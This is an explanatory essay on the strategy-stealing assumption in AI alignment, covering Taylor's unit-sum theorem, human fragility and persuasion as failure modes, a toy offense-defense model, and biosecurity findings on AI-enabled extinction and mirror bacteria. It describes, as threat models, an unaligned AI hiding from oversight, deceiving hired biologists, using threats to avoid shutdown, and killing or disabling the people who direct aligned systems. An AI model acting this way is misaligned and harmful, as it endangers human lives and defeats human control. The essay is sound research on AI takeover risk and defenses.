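# Human fragility and the strategy-stealing assumption

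## What does the strategy-stealing assumption say?

The strategy-stealing assumption is a premise in arguments about who will shape the long-run future once artificial intelligence (AI) does much of the world's work and planning. Roughly, it means that people with AI on their side can gain as much influence over that future as an AI with its own goals, provided the two start with similar resources. Paul Christiano, a researcher who ran the language model alignment team at OpenAI, gave the standard version in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) and described eleven ways it could fail. Two of them come from human weaknesses, since an enemy can kill people or talk them into things. How much those weaknesses matter depends on what the assumption means and what researchers want to use it for.

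In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Christiano defined an *aligned* AI as one that is "trying to do what you want it to do". An aligned AI can still make mistakes, because the definition concerns its aims, not its skill. The people whose wishes it serves are its *principals*. An *unaligned* AI pursues some other goal. The standard example is an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible in the universe.

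Christiano starts from a world in which unaligned AI controls 1% of all resources and humans control the other 99%. We would hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources then go to things humans like, at least in expectation. But the AI's share could grow. The blog essay *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* compares the two sides to investment firms, one that triples its money every year and one that doubles it. If the faster-growing firm starts with 1% of the money, it is ahead after twelve years and holds about 97% after twenty. The hope of keeping 99% is therefore justified only if there is some reason to think that unaligned AI can't keep growing its resources faster than humans grow theirs.

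### Taylor's symmetry argument

Jessica Taylor offered such a reason in *Strategies for Coalitions in Unit-Sum Games*. Her game has any number of players, each of whom picks an action. These actions and a fact about the environment that nobody knows together determine each player's share of a prize.

The game is *unit-sum* if the shares are never negative and always add up to 1. It is *symmetric* if relabelling the players relabels their shares in the same way, so no player's position is better than another's. A *coalition* is a set of players, and its policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for assigning actions to its members.

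Suppose a coalition in a symmetric unit-sum game contains at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for some whole number k greater than 1. Taylor proved that, given the other coalitions' policies, this coalition has a policy that secures at least (k − 1)/k of the prize in expectation, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

With k = 100 this is Christiano's case, and the proof is short:

1. The humans split into 99 groups, each the same size as the AI's coalition.
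2. Each group picks its actions from the same probability distribution that the AI uses, independently of the other groups.
3. There are now 100 groups of equal size with identical policies. By symmetry they all expect the same share; call it v.
4. The shares add up to 1, so 100v = 1. The AI expects 1/100 and the humans expect 99/100.

This guarantees only that a coalition can keep its share, not that it can increase it. The guaranteed share also rises in steps, so a coalition with 60% of the players is guaranteed only one half, because it falls short of the two-thirds that k = 3 requires. A commenter on the post pointed out that the bound can't be improved, because in some games coalitions just short of two-thirds can get no more than half.

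In some games a majority can do far better. In Taylor's example, everybody names a number and those who name the most popular number split the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly everything. This depends on keeping the number secret, and Taylor thought a small coalition would find it easier to spy on a large one than the other way round. The 99-group policy avoids this problem because each group has to coordinate only within itself, on the same scale as the AI.

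The theorem's "unit-sum" condition is hard to meet in the real world. It fixes the size of the prize, so no player can destroy part of it or gain by threatening to. Wars and extinction both violate the condition. Christiano argues that the long-run contest still comes fairly close to meeting it, because what anyone can eventually achieve depends mostly on distant stars that nobody can yet affect. Present decisions might speed up or delay the settlement of space by decades, but the relevant astronomical processes take millions of millennia, so the main thing at stake is who gets which share. He makes an exception for extinction. He also describes a case outside the theorem, in which a 1% minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an even split, and the 99% cannot copy the threat.

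Symmetry is also an idealization, because the best way to gather resources depends on an agent's position and what it already has. Taylor therefore suggests treating an "action" as a way of turning an agent's own circumstances into a plan for gathering resources. She concedes that it isn't obvious how to interpret another agent's behavior this way, so that an agent in different circumstances could copy it.

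### Flexible influence

Taylor's game supports a conclusion about people and AI only if we add the strategy-stealing assumption. Christiano states it as the claim that "for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future", a "similarly-sized group of humans" has "an analogous strategy" that lets them "capture a similar amount of flexible influence".

"Similarly-sized" refers to resources, so the claim is about a group of humans with 1% of the world's resources and an AI that also has 1%. It doesn't cover a small group of humans facing an AI that already owns most things.

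*Flexible influence* means resources and power whose final use can be decided later. An AI that wants paperclips knows its goal from the start, but humans don't know what they want in the long run and may need a very long time to work it out. If competing required committing to a final goal now, humans would lose to such an AI. The strategy-stealing assumption is that humans can compete without making that commitment, because most of what helps a paperclip maximizer today (money, computing power, factories, a good reputation) would help almost anybody.

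The assumption seems to hold for plain resource gathering. Christiano writes that the aligned AI can do exactly what the unaligned AI does, "except the money goes into the aligned AI's bank account instead". Other strategies are harder to copy. If an agent gets ahead by working with others who share its values, a majority can copy a minority's strategy, but not the reverse. Or a parliament might have obscure rules that allow a maneuver which advances one set of values and would be useless for any other. The people who lose out could perhaps set up a different parliament, but Christiano is unsure whether even that would restore the balance.

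Wei Dai, who raised many of the objections in the comments on the post, separates the assumption from the further claim that people who keep flexible influence will get most of what they really want. That further claim could fail because people might have to make some highly consequential decisions early, before they have thought long enough to make them well. Humans could then match the AI's resources and still lose much of the value they were trying to preserve.

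### What "stealing" means

The name comes from a game theory proof about certain two-player games, such as Hex, in which both players have the same moves available and an extra move never hurts. Suppose the second player had a strategy that was certain to win. The first player could make any opening move and then use that strategy, playing as if second. Both players would then be certain to win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such strategy. The proof doesn't involve spying on the other player, and it doesn't show the first player how to play well, because it only rules out a winning strategy for the second.

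Christiano's assumption is likewise a claim about which strategies exist, though the word "stealing" has misled people about this. Wei Dai worried that an unaligned AI might follow a "cryptic" strategy, meaning a long-term plan that the aligned AI can't observe or understand. Christiano replied that the aligned AI would use whatever procedure the unaligned AI had used to come up with its plan, rather than observing and copying the plan. Wei Dai then asked why he didn't call it "strategy matching", which would have been clearer, and Christiano answered that stealing in this sense just means "using the hypothetical strategy the second player could have used".

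Wei Dai wasn't satisfied and objected that an aligned AI can't literally run the same planning procedure as an unaligned one. An unaligned AI plans toward a fixed final goal, while an aligned AI has only principals who haven't made up their minds. Christiano agreed that the assumption is supposed to bridge this gap, which requires good plans for having a long-term impact to translate into good plans for acquiring flexible influence. He also suggested that an aligned AI should do at least as well as one that understood nothing about its user and looked for a strategy useful for a wide variety of long-term goals.

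Wei Dai's last example in the exchange was a game of chess against a superhuman AI. He can see that his opponent is getting the better position, but knowing this doesn't help him. He would have to hand every decision to an AI of his own that plays to win. Even if a winning strategy exists, an AI that keeps deferring to its user's judgment about each step may be unable to carry it out.

This seems right, but Christiano partly answers it elsewhere in the thread. The instruction he has in mind is closer to "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it" than to "start a car company". An AI with that instruction can choose its own means, much like the chess program, and then hands over what it gains. The alignment problem is whether anyone can build an AI that competes that hard and still hands over the gains.

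### Why alignment researchers care

If the strategy-stealing assumption holds, aligned AI only needs to be as capable as unaligned AI. One might otherwise expect it to need an advantage because, as Rohin Shah explained in a comment summarizing the post, an unaligned AI has to pursue only one particular goal, whereas an aligned AI has to cope with the fact that its principals don't yet know what they want. In that case, alignment research needs to make alignment *competitive*, meaning that a method for aligning AI shouldn't make it much weaker, slower or more expensive than AI built without the method.

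That is still hard, but much easier than specifying a good future in advance. Christiano calls this lowering the goalposts, and says it is an important part of why he thinks alignment can be solved.

It also explains why a safe but slow AI wouldn't be enough. Christiano told Filan that he expects machines to eventually do virtually all important cognitive work. If delegating to AI is by far the most efficient way to get things done, people who dislike the results have no comparably efficient alternative, and opting out becomes a difficult coordination problem. People who insist on the slow AI fall behind those who don't, much as the slower investment firm did.

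Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, turned the idea into a test for a single AI system or training procedure in *Operationalizing Compatibility with Strategy-Stealing* (2020). The test treats training as a process that takes in a goal and produces an AI that pursues it. For each goal, it ranks all possible policies by how well they serve that goal, then finds the top slice of the ranking from which a random pick would do as well as the trained AI. If the slice is the top 1/1,024, the AI has 10 bits of optimization power for that goal, because halving the ranking ten times leaves 1/1,024 of it. (Hubinger weights simple policies more heavily than complicated ones.) Training is compatible with strategy-stealing if this number varies little across all the goals that people might want their AI to pursue.

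His example of a failure is an AI aligned with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. It tries to do whatever Pichai tells it, but it is much better at making money for Google than at leaving the world in a good state, because profit is easy to measure. Pichai gives it power to make that profit, perhaps because Google's competitors are doing the same, and his other values gradually lose out even though no AI in the example is unaligned. Hubinger's property belongs to one system, while Christiano's assumption concerns a world of several competing parties, so people who use the same phrase for both can easily misunderstand each other.

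### How far the assumption can be trusted

Christiano finds the assumption plausible enough to use as a default, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. He spends most of his post looking for ways it could fail, and he considers alignment failure the most important. If every sufficiently smart AI wanted paperclips, building one would only help people who wanted paperclips.

In a comment, Lukas Finnveden grouped most of the remaining failures by cause. Some arise because certain goals make influence easier to gather. A goal whose success is easy to check is easier to train an AI on, and a simple goal is easier for allies to unite around. Others arise because Taylor's argument requires the world to be zero-sum, and it isn't. Still others arise because people want things besides influence. In Christiano's example, an AI with 1% of the world's resources spends all of them on the long-run future,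 while humans spend only a tenth of theirs. The AI might then get something like 10% of the influence.

Christiano concludes that strategy-stealing "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to act on, and he treats the possible failures as a list of risks to think about one at a time. He adds that a large majority could often stop a minority more easily than match it. Shah agreed that humans who had solved alignment, held 99% of the resources and weren't fighting among themselves would probably keep their 99%, but he was puzzled about how the world would reach that situation. In the scenarios he usually worries about, people fail to solve alignment and deploy unaligned AI anyway, and he would expect that AI to end up with most of the resources. A world like Christiano's could still come about if alignment were mostly solved and somebody built an unaligned AI by accident or out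 of malice.

The outcome of a conflict between the two sides would depend heavily on the *offense-defense balance*, which is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount spent on attack. If it takes ten dollars of defense to cancel one dollar of attack, a party with 1% of the resources can force everybody else to spend a tenth of theirs on defense. This imbalance doesn't break the symmetry on its own, because the humans' AI could attack just as efficiently, but it does if only one side has something that is easy to destroy.

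## Why would human fragility break the assumption?

People may be exactly the kind of thing that only one side has to protect. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't need anybody to stay alive. An aligned AI works for people, who can die in a plague or change their minds after a clever conversation. Christiano calls these two weaknesses "human fragility" and "persuasion as fragility", and spends a few short paragraphs on each. The argument behind both is easier to check in steps:

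1. An aligned AI's goal refers to living people, who have to survive and think before anybody knows what the goal amounts to.
2. An attacker can kill those people, or change what they want, cheaply.
3. The unaligned AI's goal doesn't depend on living people.
4. Doing the same to the unaligned AI would gain the humans nothing comparable.

If all four premises hold, the unaligned AI has a strategy that a group of humans with the same resources can't match. The strategy-stealing assumption covers *any* strategy, so one exception makes it false. This doesn't show how much influence the humans would lose.

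### Checking the premises

The assumption is attractive because it is supposed to let humans compete before they decide what they want, and the first premise comes from this same feature. An aligned AI has no finished goal to work from, only a reference to certain people and the expectation that they will eventually decide. Christiano thinks this is the fundamental long-term problem. "Do what this human wants" is a simple description of human values only for someone who has access to that human.

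An AI told to pursue whatever humans value is like a messenger ordered to carry out the instructions in a sealed letter. The short order is enough for anyone who has the letter, but if the letter burns, the order is useless, however loyal the messenger. A paperclip maximizer doesn't have this weakness, because its goal is part of its own program and every copy of the program includes it. The human case is worse than the analogy suggests, because people are still working out what they value, so nobody can store a finished copy somewhere safe.

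The second premise concerns how many resources an attack would take compared with what its victims control. Christiano mentions an engineered plague and the destruction of ecosystems that people depend on, and how much either would take is an empirical question about biology and defenses. If killing some people took as many resources as those people own, an attacker would do no better than by competing for their resources in the ordinary way.

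The third premise is too strong. Christiano points out that values implemented in machines rely on a lot of complex infrastructure, and that this reliance could be a bigger or smaller liability than people's reliance on ecosystems. An unaligned AI needs chips and electricity, and early on it may need human workers to supply them, in which case a plague would hurt it too.

The argument needs only a difference in fragility, which is enough to give one side a strategy that works less well for the other. Shah's summary accordingly claims only that the unaligned AI "might not be as fragile as we are". The kind of damage also differs. Bombing a data center reduces what an AI can do, but any surviving copy keeps the same goal. Killing all of an aligned AI's principals could leave its factories and data centers intact but nobody to decide what they should be used for.

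*A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* supports the fourth premise by noting that an AI's power might increase if all humans were dead, but humanity's wouldn't. The essay suggests that humans could copy the AI's way of thinking, including whatever lets it come up with a clever way to kill everybody. This remedy resembles Christiano's answer about cryptic strategies.

An aligned AI that thinks the same way as the attacker will find the same plan, but this doesn't seem to help much, because carrying out the plan would defeat the AI's own purpose. The AI could use the plan to work out what to defend against, which has some value. But defense takes resources, and an attacker with nobody to protect can use those resources for something else.

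Part of the difference between humans and the AI comes from their shares of resources rather than from fragility. If humans hold 99% of the world's resources and the AI holds 1%, killing the humans opens up 99% for the AI, while destroying the AI gains the humans only 1%. The assumption compares groups of equal size, so the AI should be compared with a human group that also holds 1%. Such a group could release a plague too, if it had a vaccine and was willing to kill everybody else. Most groups wouldn't, because they care about the victims or depend on them. The strategy is therefore hard to copy mainly because of what people want, and only partly because their bodies are vulnerable.

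In the comments, Wei Dai raised the extreme case of people who want everybody dead, for example to end suffering, and who could build an AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want a barren universe have an advantage, and compared it to fragility and to recklessness (his name for the advantage of not caring whether the world survives). An attack on humanity can be worthwhile to them even if it brings in no resources.

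### Which part of Taylor's theorem fails

Taylor's theorem requires symmetry and a prize of fixed size, and human fragility breaks the symmetry. An AI that releases a plague may end up with everything, but its human opponents may end up with nothing if they release the same plague.

The prize can stay the same size even if everybody dies, because the distant stars are still there for the AI to collect. If the AI dies as well, nobody collects them, and the fixed-prize condition also fails. Wei Dai argues in *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* (2026) that strategy-stealing fails because the fixed-prize condition is violated, but according to one reply, only two of Christiano's eleven failures violate that condition.

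Human fragility affects which remedies could work. In *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"* (2025), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, separates two kinds of competitive problem. In an arms race, both sides would prefer smaller arsenals, so both have a reason to agree on limits. In the other kind, competition puts good values at a disadvantage even if nobody wastes anything. Carlsmith puts the need to protect "frail biological humans" in the second group. An AI that benefits from people's deaths has no reason of its own to sign a treaty against killing them, so people would have to offer it something or be able to punish it.

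### Bodies, minds and arguments

*Bodily fragility* means that people are easy to kill, infect or deprive of what they need to live. In Christiano's example, an AI that cares only about paperclips could get ahead by releasing an engineered plague or by using the threat of one to bargain.

*Persuasion as fragility* is the weakness an AI has when someone can change its goal by changing what a person wants. If the goal is "whatever Paul wants", an attacker can leave Paul alive and change what he wants, which could work better than killing him. If Paul dies, the attacker still has to take his resources, perhaps from an AI that is following his last instructions. But if Paul comes to want what the attacker wants, his AI will competently hand everything over, because that is now what Paul wants.

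Christiano thinks persuasion is easier to defend against, because people can stop talking to each other except in very controlled settings. But while people might be relatively happy to isolate themselves physically from anything scary, they would lose much more by giving up contact with other people.

*Asymmetric persuasion* is a similar but separate problem. It may be easier to argue people into some values than others, whoever does the arguing. Christiano imagines a world in which a simple ideology like "maximize the complexity of the universe" wins people over more easily than complex and subtle values do. Its supporters can then gain influence through persuasion in a way that people with subtle values can't copy.

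The two persuasion problems have different causes, so either could exist without the other. If all values were equally easy to argue for, asymmetric persuasion would disappear, but persuasion as fragility would remain, because Paul would still be persuadable and a paperclip maximizer still wouldn't be. If nobody ever built an unaligned AI, every group would consist of persuadable people, so being persuadable would put no group at a special disadvantage. But asymmetric persuasion could remain, because simple ideologies could still spread faster than subtle ones.

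Christiano considers asymmetric persuasion more important than fragility because it matters before anybody has powerful AI. He also expects technology to make persuasion harder to judge. If a brute-force search found an argument that convinced people to maximize complexity, he wouldn't conclude that their decision was probably fine. But he endorses some kinds of argument and deliberation, so a defense that blocked all persuasion would also block some arguments that people want to hear, and might need to hear before they can settle on a goal.

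### Two reasons to keep people alive

An aligned AI has two reasons to keep its principals alive. They are the source of its goal, because they will eventually decide what it should do. It also protects them for their own sake, because they want to live. Christiano raises this under his eleventh failure, which covers everything people care about besides influence over the long-term future. He worries that people will find it hard to separate "humans as repository of values" from "humans as an object of preferences", which will make it harder for them to defend themselves.

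In his talk, Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a security guard you hire to protect your children. The guard does the work, your values direct it, and your children are what you value. If an attacker kills the children, you lose what you care about most, but you can still direct the guard. If the attacker kills you instead, the children are alive but the guard has no employer. When an aligned AI replaces the guard, the same people are usually both the parent and the children, so one attack does both kinds of damage.

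The two reasons call for very different amounts of protection. If people mattered only as a source of values, keeping a few hundred in a deep shelter might be enough, provided everyone else was content to let them decide. Putting people in cold storage and reviving them later might also be enough. Christiano thinks this is workable, though most people would be very unhappy with a world that made it necessary. He thinks our world almost certainly won't require it.

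But a plague that kills everybody outside the shelter is still a catastrophe for anyone who cares about the dead. Protecting the whole population while letting people live lives they want is much more expensive. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who finds strategy-stealing a useful idea, conceded in his reply to Wei Dai's 2026 post that matching a rival may in principle take "very aggressive and undesirable actions". His example was living in a biobunker, a shelter against biological attack, while limiting one's exposure to outside ideas.

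Finnveden also separates these two reasons, in different words, in his comment *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*. His grouping of the failures leaves out value drift between generations and the possibility that we live in a simulation. The numbers in the table are Christiano's.

| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| Some goals make flexible influence easier to gather | AI alignment (1), alignment of institutions (3), coordination (9); in part, human fragility (4), persuasion as fragility (5) and asymmetric persuasion (6) |
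| The real world isn't zero-sum | Threats in bargaining (7), recklessness (8) |
| People want things besides influence | Human fragility (4), persuasion as fragility (5), asymmetric persuasion (6), other preferences (11) |

Finnveden puts both kinds of fragility in the first row and again in the last. The first row applies insofar as some values need humans to keep surviving to determine what the resources are eventually for, which is the point about people as a source. He also includes them in the last row because people want to stay alive and to stay in touch with the rest of the world "without going insane".

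A reliable record of what someone values, or of how they would work that out, could remove fragility from the first row, since an attacker would then gain much less by killing them. Fragility would remain in the last row, because the person would still want to live and would spend resources on staying alive that a rival without such wishes could spend on growth.

### Striking first

A popular objection to the idea of copying an opponent's strategy uses the example of a cowboy duel. In a forum discussion of the assumption, one commenter described a slow cowboy who isn't worried about his fast opponent because he plans to steal the other man's strategy. The opponent shoots him. As he falls, he realizes that the strategy was to shoot first and decides to copy it. The commenter added that equal reflexes wouldn't save him either. If your opponent has a workable way to eliminate you, you will see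 it too late to copy it.

Another participant replied, much as Christiano had, that the assumption is only about which strategies exist, and that "shoot first" exists for both cowboys from the start.

This is the right reading of the assumption, but it doesn't dispose of the whole objection. The commenter went on to describe what the human version of shooting first would be, namely destroying the rogue AI with overwhelming force. To do that, people would have to know that the AI exists and is planning an attack, and an AI with 1% of the resources has every reason to hide from those who hold the other 99%. Billions of people living in known cities can't hide from it in the same way. A first strike is available to both sides only if both can find their target. (The commenter also claimed that a hostile group with just 0.25% of the world's resources would probably win today, because current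 technology favors offense so heavily, but gave no evidence for the figure.)

Even when humans can copy a first strike perfectly, doing so can be a terrible idea. Suppose 99 human groups and one AI are equally strong, and each tries to kill all the others and take everything. By symmetry, each has a 1% chance of being the sole survivor. The human groups together keep 99% of the expected influence, which is all that Taylor's theorem guarantees, but at least 98 of them are killed. Keeping their share of expected influence is therefore not enough for people who care about staying alive.

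Humans need a defense that is ready before the attack. A participant in the discussion of *An AI defense offense symmetry thesis* noted that this game, unlike the one in the strategy-stealing argument, isn't symmetric. The defender first gets some time to build defenses, and the attacker can then respond to them. Humans with most of the world's resources don't have to copy anything in such a game. Whether they can stop an attack depends on which defenses are possible and how many resources those defenses require.

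### What a large majority can afford

A toy model, with numbers invented for illustration, shows how the harm from fragility depends on the two sides' shares of resources. The sides start with resources totaling 100. Each spends its own resources on attacks or defenses, and its final influence is its share of what is left.

Suppose first that a standing defense makes people completely safe and costs 20, whatever the attacker does. The defense might include sealed buildings, vaccines and controlled communication.

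Protecting a population from a plague takes about as much effort whether the attacker is large or small, so suppose the defense uses 20 units of the humans' resources in either case. If the humans start with 99 units and the AI with 1, the humans end with 79 against 1, or 98.75% of the total. They have used about a fifth of their resources but lost only a quarter of a percentage point of influence. If each side starts with 50, the humans end with 30 against 50, or 37.5%, and lose 12.5 percentage points.

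Now suppose that people can block each attack, but blocking takes ten times the resources of attacking. The AI has 1 unit and the humans have 99. The AI spends 0.5 on an attack, and the humans spend 5 to block it. That leaves the AI with 0.5 and the humans with 94, or about 99.5% of the total. The humans' share has risen from 99% because they spent only about a twentieth of their resources, while the AI spent half of its own.

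In general, let the humans have H and the AI have A, and let each unit of attack cost r units to block. If the AI spends a, the humans' share falls only when

(H − ra) / (A − a) < H / A,

which simplifies to r > H/A. For an attacker with 1% of the resources, blocked attacks therefore pay only if blocking costs more than 99 times as much as attacking. Suppose the ratio is 150. An attack costing 0.5 then costs the humans 75 and leaves them with 24 against 0.5, which is still about 98%. At a ratio of 198, the same attack uses up everything they have. With equal starting shares the threshold is 1, so any attack that costs more to block than to launch is worth making, even though it never harms anybody.

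These are one-off costs, and a defense that slows growth every year would be more dangerous. Suppose the AI's resources grow by 10% a year and the humans' by only 8%, because the humans spend a fifth of their returns on protection. If the humans start with 99% of all resources, they still hold about 97.5% after fifty years and 94% after a hundred, and the AI catches up after roughly 250. A large majority therefore has plenty of time to find a cheaper defense or shut the AI down, but it would eventually lose its majority if it kept spending this much.

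The result is very different if no defense works. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that somebody carries out an attack that kills everyone. The chance that people survive ten years is then 0.95^10, or about 60%, and the chance that they survive fifty years is about 8%. These chances don't depend on how resources are divided at the start, so people with 99% of the resources are in as much danger as people with 50%. After ten years, a side that starts with 99% of the resources can expect only about 59% of the influence, because it has none if everyone has died.

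Maintaining a defense looks much better by comparison. Suppose the standing defense still takes 20 units of resources, but cuts the yearly risk from 5% to 0.5% rather than to zero. People then have a 95% chance of surviving ten years. A side that started with 99 can expect about 94% of the influence instead of 59%. A side that started with 50 also gains from the defense, but only from 30% to about 36%, because the defense takes so much of what it has.

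The fixed 5% risk is the most questionable number here. A side with 99% of the resources could inspect laboratories, watch for suspicious purchases and search for hidden AI systems, all of which should lower the chance that anybody manages an attack. But then the attack isn't really unstoppable, and the majority has enough resources to defend itself even if defense requires a very large amount. Those resources would not help if no defense existed.

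## How easily could an attacker kill people at scale, and what would protect them?

The toy model didn't specify how likely an attack is to succeed or how much people would have to spend to stop it. Both depend on what the attacker is trying to do. It could try to kill everybody, kill or disable only the few people who direct the most powerful AI systems, or destroy what people need to survive, such as crops, clean water and electricity. These aims take very different amounts of force, and a defense against one may not work against another, since a vaccine, for example, won't stop a drone.

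### Killing everyone

In 2025 a small team at RAND, an American research organization, studied whether AI could drive humans extinct. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, described the study in Scientific American in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. It asked only whether an AI could kill everyone using nuclear weapons, disease or climate change, not whether it would want to.

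Nuclear weapons probably wouldn't be enough to kill everyone. Even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, they couldn't hit everybody. The fires would put less ash into the air than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the farmland. Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough either, since people could move toward the poles.

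Disease looked more dangerous. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But his team concluded that deliberate design could probably bring the death rate close to 100%, and that an AI could spread the pathogen around the world quickly. The AI would then have to deal with communities that isolated themselves in response. The team also found one climate scenario that could work. Industry can make greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide, and the amount needed to leave humans nowhere to live is less than the mass of plastic people produce each year.

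So the hypothesis failed, although Vermeer stresses that either route would be immensely difficult. He thinks an AI could succeed only if it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the relevant physical systems, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after society had collapsed.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI already in control wouldn't need advanced weapons or speed, since it would have billions of years to kill everyone. That is probably true, but it assumes that humans have already lost control. The strategy-stealing argument concerns an AI with perhaps 1% of the world's resources, which still has to take control from people who have capable AI of their own.

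A better reason not to find the RAND study reassuring is that an AI that wants influence doesn't have to kill every human. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who leads biosecurity grantmaking at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), discussed this in a 2025 podcast interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. An AI might gamble on using biological weapons to cripple humanity, then rebuild from what was left and attack the survivors later. Wiblin added that a credible threat might be enough for an AI that only wanted to avoid being shut down.

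Even a plague that killed nearly everybody wouldn't necessarily leave an aligned AI without principals. If AI already ran most of the economy, 800,000 survivors could in principle still direct all of it.

### Destroying what people live on

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2024, warned researchers about the danger of *mirror bacteria*, which don't exist yet. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses the same form of the most important ones, and mirror bacteria would use the opposite form.

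Immune systems recognize germs largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror germ. This applies to people, many animals and possibly plants. Some of the scientists who gave the warning in *Science* estimated in Think Global Health that somebody could build such an organism within 10 to 30 years. The *Science* group included two Nobel laureates, and some of its members had spent years working toward the technology they now oppose.

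Snyder-Beattie compares the spread of mirror bacteria to everyone living without an immune system. He expects tiny amounts of them to turn up almost everywhere, including in soil and on the wind, though he doesn't expect them to replace ordinary bacteria. Nobody could treat the forests and crops. Antibiotics might protect some people, but only if they took them every day for the rest of their lives, and all the antibiotics produced in America, including those farmers now use, would cover about 10% of Americans.

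He is very unsure about all this. If somebody released mirror bacteria tomorrow, he thinks the chance of catastrophe would probably be above 10% but not necessarily above 80%. He used to put the risk of extinction from mirror bacteria at 1% or 2%. He has lowered it to perhaps 0.25% because nearly all the scientists in the field now agree not to build them.

That agreement is much less comforting if the attacker is an AI. Scientists and governments have an excellent reason not to create mirror life, because it would kill them too. People have long made the same argument about contagious weapons in general, and Snyder-Beattie considers it strong, though the Soviet Union still spent heavily on a contagious weapon. An AI that no longer needs human workers doesn't have this reason to hold back, so mirror life could give one side an extra weapon.

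Attacks on infrastructure are more likely to harm the attacker too. In a RAND scenario, an AI controls robots, drones, and the systems that run water and power supplies. Cutting off the power would hurt people, but it would also shut down data centers, and an AI with only a small share of the world's resources may depend on the same grid as everyone else. Food would be a better target for such an AI because it doesn't need food itself.

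### Killing the people in charge

Snyder-Beattie imagines a person in a box. An attacker and a defender can each release any biological or chemical agent into the box, and he thinks the attacker would probably win. He then imagines ten people in ten connected boxes. The attacker infects the first person, who may be beyond help, but the defender can save the others by building a wall.

Real populations are more like the ten boxes, because people live far apart and it is hard to deliver anything harmful to all of them. Many poisons exist, for example, but a poison doesn't copy itself, so somebody has to bring it to every victim. This protection mostly disappears if the targets are few and the attacker knows where they are. If an AI takes its instructions from a handful of executives or officials, those people are nearly in the one-box situation, and an attacker could also use a bomb or a hired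 gunman against them.

How much an attacker would achieve by killing the leaders an AI answers to depends on what the AI does afterwards. If authority passes automatically to deputies, the attack may cause only a few days of confusion. If nobody has settled the succession, the AI might stop working, or two groups might both claim to be its rightful principals. Making people ill could be nearly as effective as killing them, because an AI that needs approval for every important step can't do much while everyone who could give that approval is in the hospital.

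People can make this kind of attack harder with guards, secret locations and an agreed line of succession, as governments already do for heads of state. These measures don't limit what the aligned AI may do. Sharing control among more people, say a million, would help even more, since an attacker would then have to attack a whole population. But a million people take longer to agree than five do, which could slow the aligned AI whenever it has to wait for their decision.

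### Is attack cheaper than defense?

Biology has a reputation for favoring the attacker, and Snyder-Beattie gives an example. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of vaccine against a single virus. A postdoctoral researcher later made a closely related virus for about $100,000, so the vaccine cost about 10,000 times as much as making the virus. If an attacker had to spend ten times as much, to acquire expertise and avoid the checks on orders for synthetic DNA, the ratio would still be about 1,000 to 1.

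Both ratios are far above the toy model's threshold of 99 to 1. At 1,000 to 1, an attacker with 1% of the resources could exhaust everybody else by spending a tenth of what it has. But the comparison exaggerates the problem in two ways. It leaves out the attacker's cost of producing and spreading the virus. And the vaccine was a single purchase for a whole country, whose economy now produces about $30 trillion a year.

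The ratio becomes frightening only if the attacker can keep inventing new germs and each one needs its own vaccine. A mask or an air filter stops particles whatever they are made of, so people don't have to buy another one for each new germ. In the toy model, a large majority could easily afford a standing defense like this. The offense-defense balance in biology is therefore very bad for defenses that target one germ at a time, but may be quite good for physical barriers.

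Attackers also have to do difficult laboratory work, and AI might make that easier. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants spent eight weeks working without human guidance on five tasks that together modeled making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use large language models, the AI behind chatbots, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests.

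The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) did, compared with 5 of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks and tended to get further before getting stuck. When the researchers pooled all the results afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

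This is some evidence that good instructions aren't enough for people who have never worked in a laboratory, but it is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers because so few people in either group succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

Hong and colleagues also warn against treating the result as a worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and AI has improved a lot since then. More importantly for the strategy-stealing assumption, the trial tested novices with an AI assistant, not a capable AI with its own plan. Such an AI could hire trained biologists, deceive them about the purpose of their work, or eventually use robots. It would still need people or machines to do the physical work, which is why Vermeer's list includes persuading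 people to help.

### Masks, clean air and shelters

Snyder-Beattie estimates a 1% to 3% chance that a biological catastrophe will threaten human survival within our lifetimes. His team believes a four-part plan of protective equipment, clean buildings, early detection and medicine could cut the risk from the worst biological catastrophes by at least half. Most of the plan is meant to keep people alive and society running until effective medicines are available.

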